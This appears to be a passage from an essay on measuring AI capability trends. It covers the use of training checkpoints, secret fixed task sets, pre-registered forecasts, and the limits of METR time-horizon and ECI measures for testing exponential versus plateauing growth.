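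Developers save copies of a model during training, and these checkpoints could supply dozens of scores a year. They would show when a capability appeared rather than when the company released it, and repeated measurements would reduce noise. But checkpoints from the same run share its data, design and methods, so they provide almost no evidence about whether the next run will bring another gain of the same size, which is the uncertainty that the term $s/\sqrt{T}$ describes. Retraining a model of fixed size every few months with the company's latest methods would be more useful. It could separate the effect of better methods from that of a one-time increase in size, as long as the new methods also work on small models. Outsiders would need the developer's cooperation for either approach.

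A fixed set of tasks removes a different error, which arises when the test changes along with the models. Jaffe and Sherburn keep their tasks secret and compare every model with fixed reference runs, so an old score doesn't change when a new model arrives, as it can on the ECI. They also designed the tasks so that the best possible score is far above what experts achieve. The approach assumes that the tasks will stay secret and relevant, and that progress on them is typical of progress elsewhere. The study used only eight tasks, and the choice of tasks caused most of the uncertainty about individual models. Much of that error was common to all the models, so Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any single score.

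Researchers can avoid the problem of searching by registering their forecasts in advance. If they name a date or a growth rate before the data arrive, a simple test is enough, and an $F$ of 7.2 does correspond to a p-value of 0.008. In the invented comparison, forecasts based on 15 and 29 points a year differ by 7 points after six months and 14 points after a year. With an error of 2 points in both the current score and the new one, and steps of 3 points a year, the one-year gap is 3.4 times the standard error of the forecast. With steps of 8 points, it is only 1.6 times the standard error, and the forecasters would have to wait longer or check several periods.

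A registered forecast needs a measure that still works when the date arrives. In February 2026, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* argued that METR's time horizons would level off unless there was another breakthrough as large as reasoning. The essay had chosen its plateauing curve by how well it fitted past data, so only new results could test it fairly. Its projections stayed close to those of METR's exponential trend until about 3 July 2026 and then separated, so later results should have shown which was right. But by then METR's tasks had become too easy to measure the best models well. The ECI record kept rising at its earlier pace over that summer, which counts against a general plateau but does not settle a forecast about time horizons.
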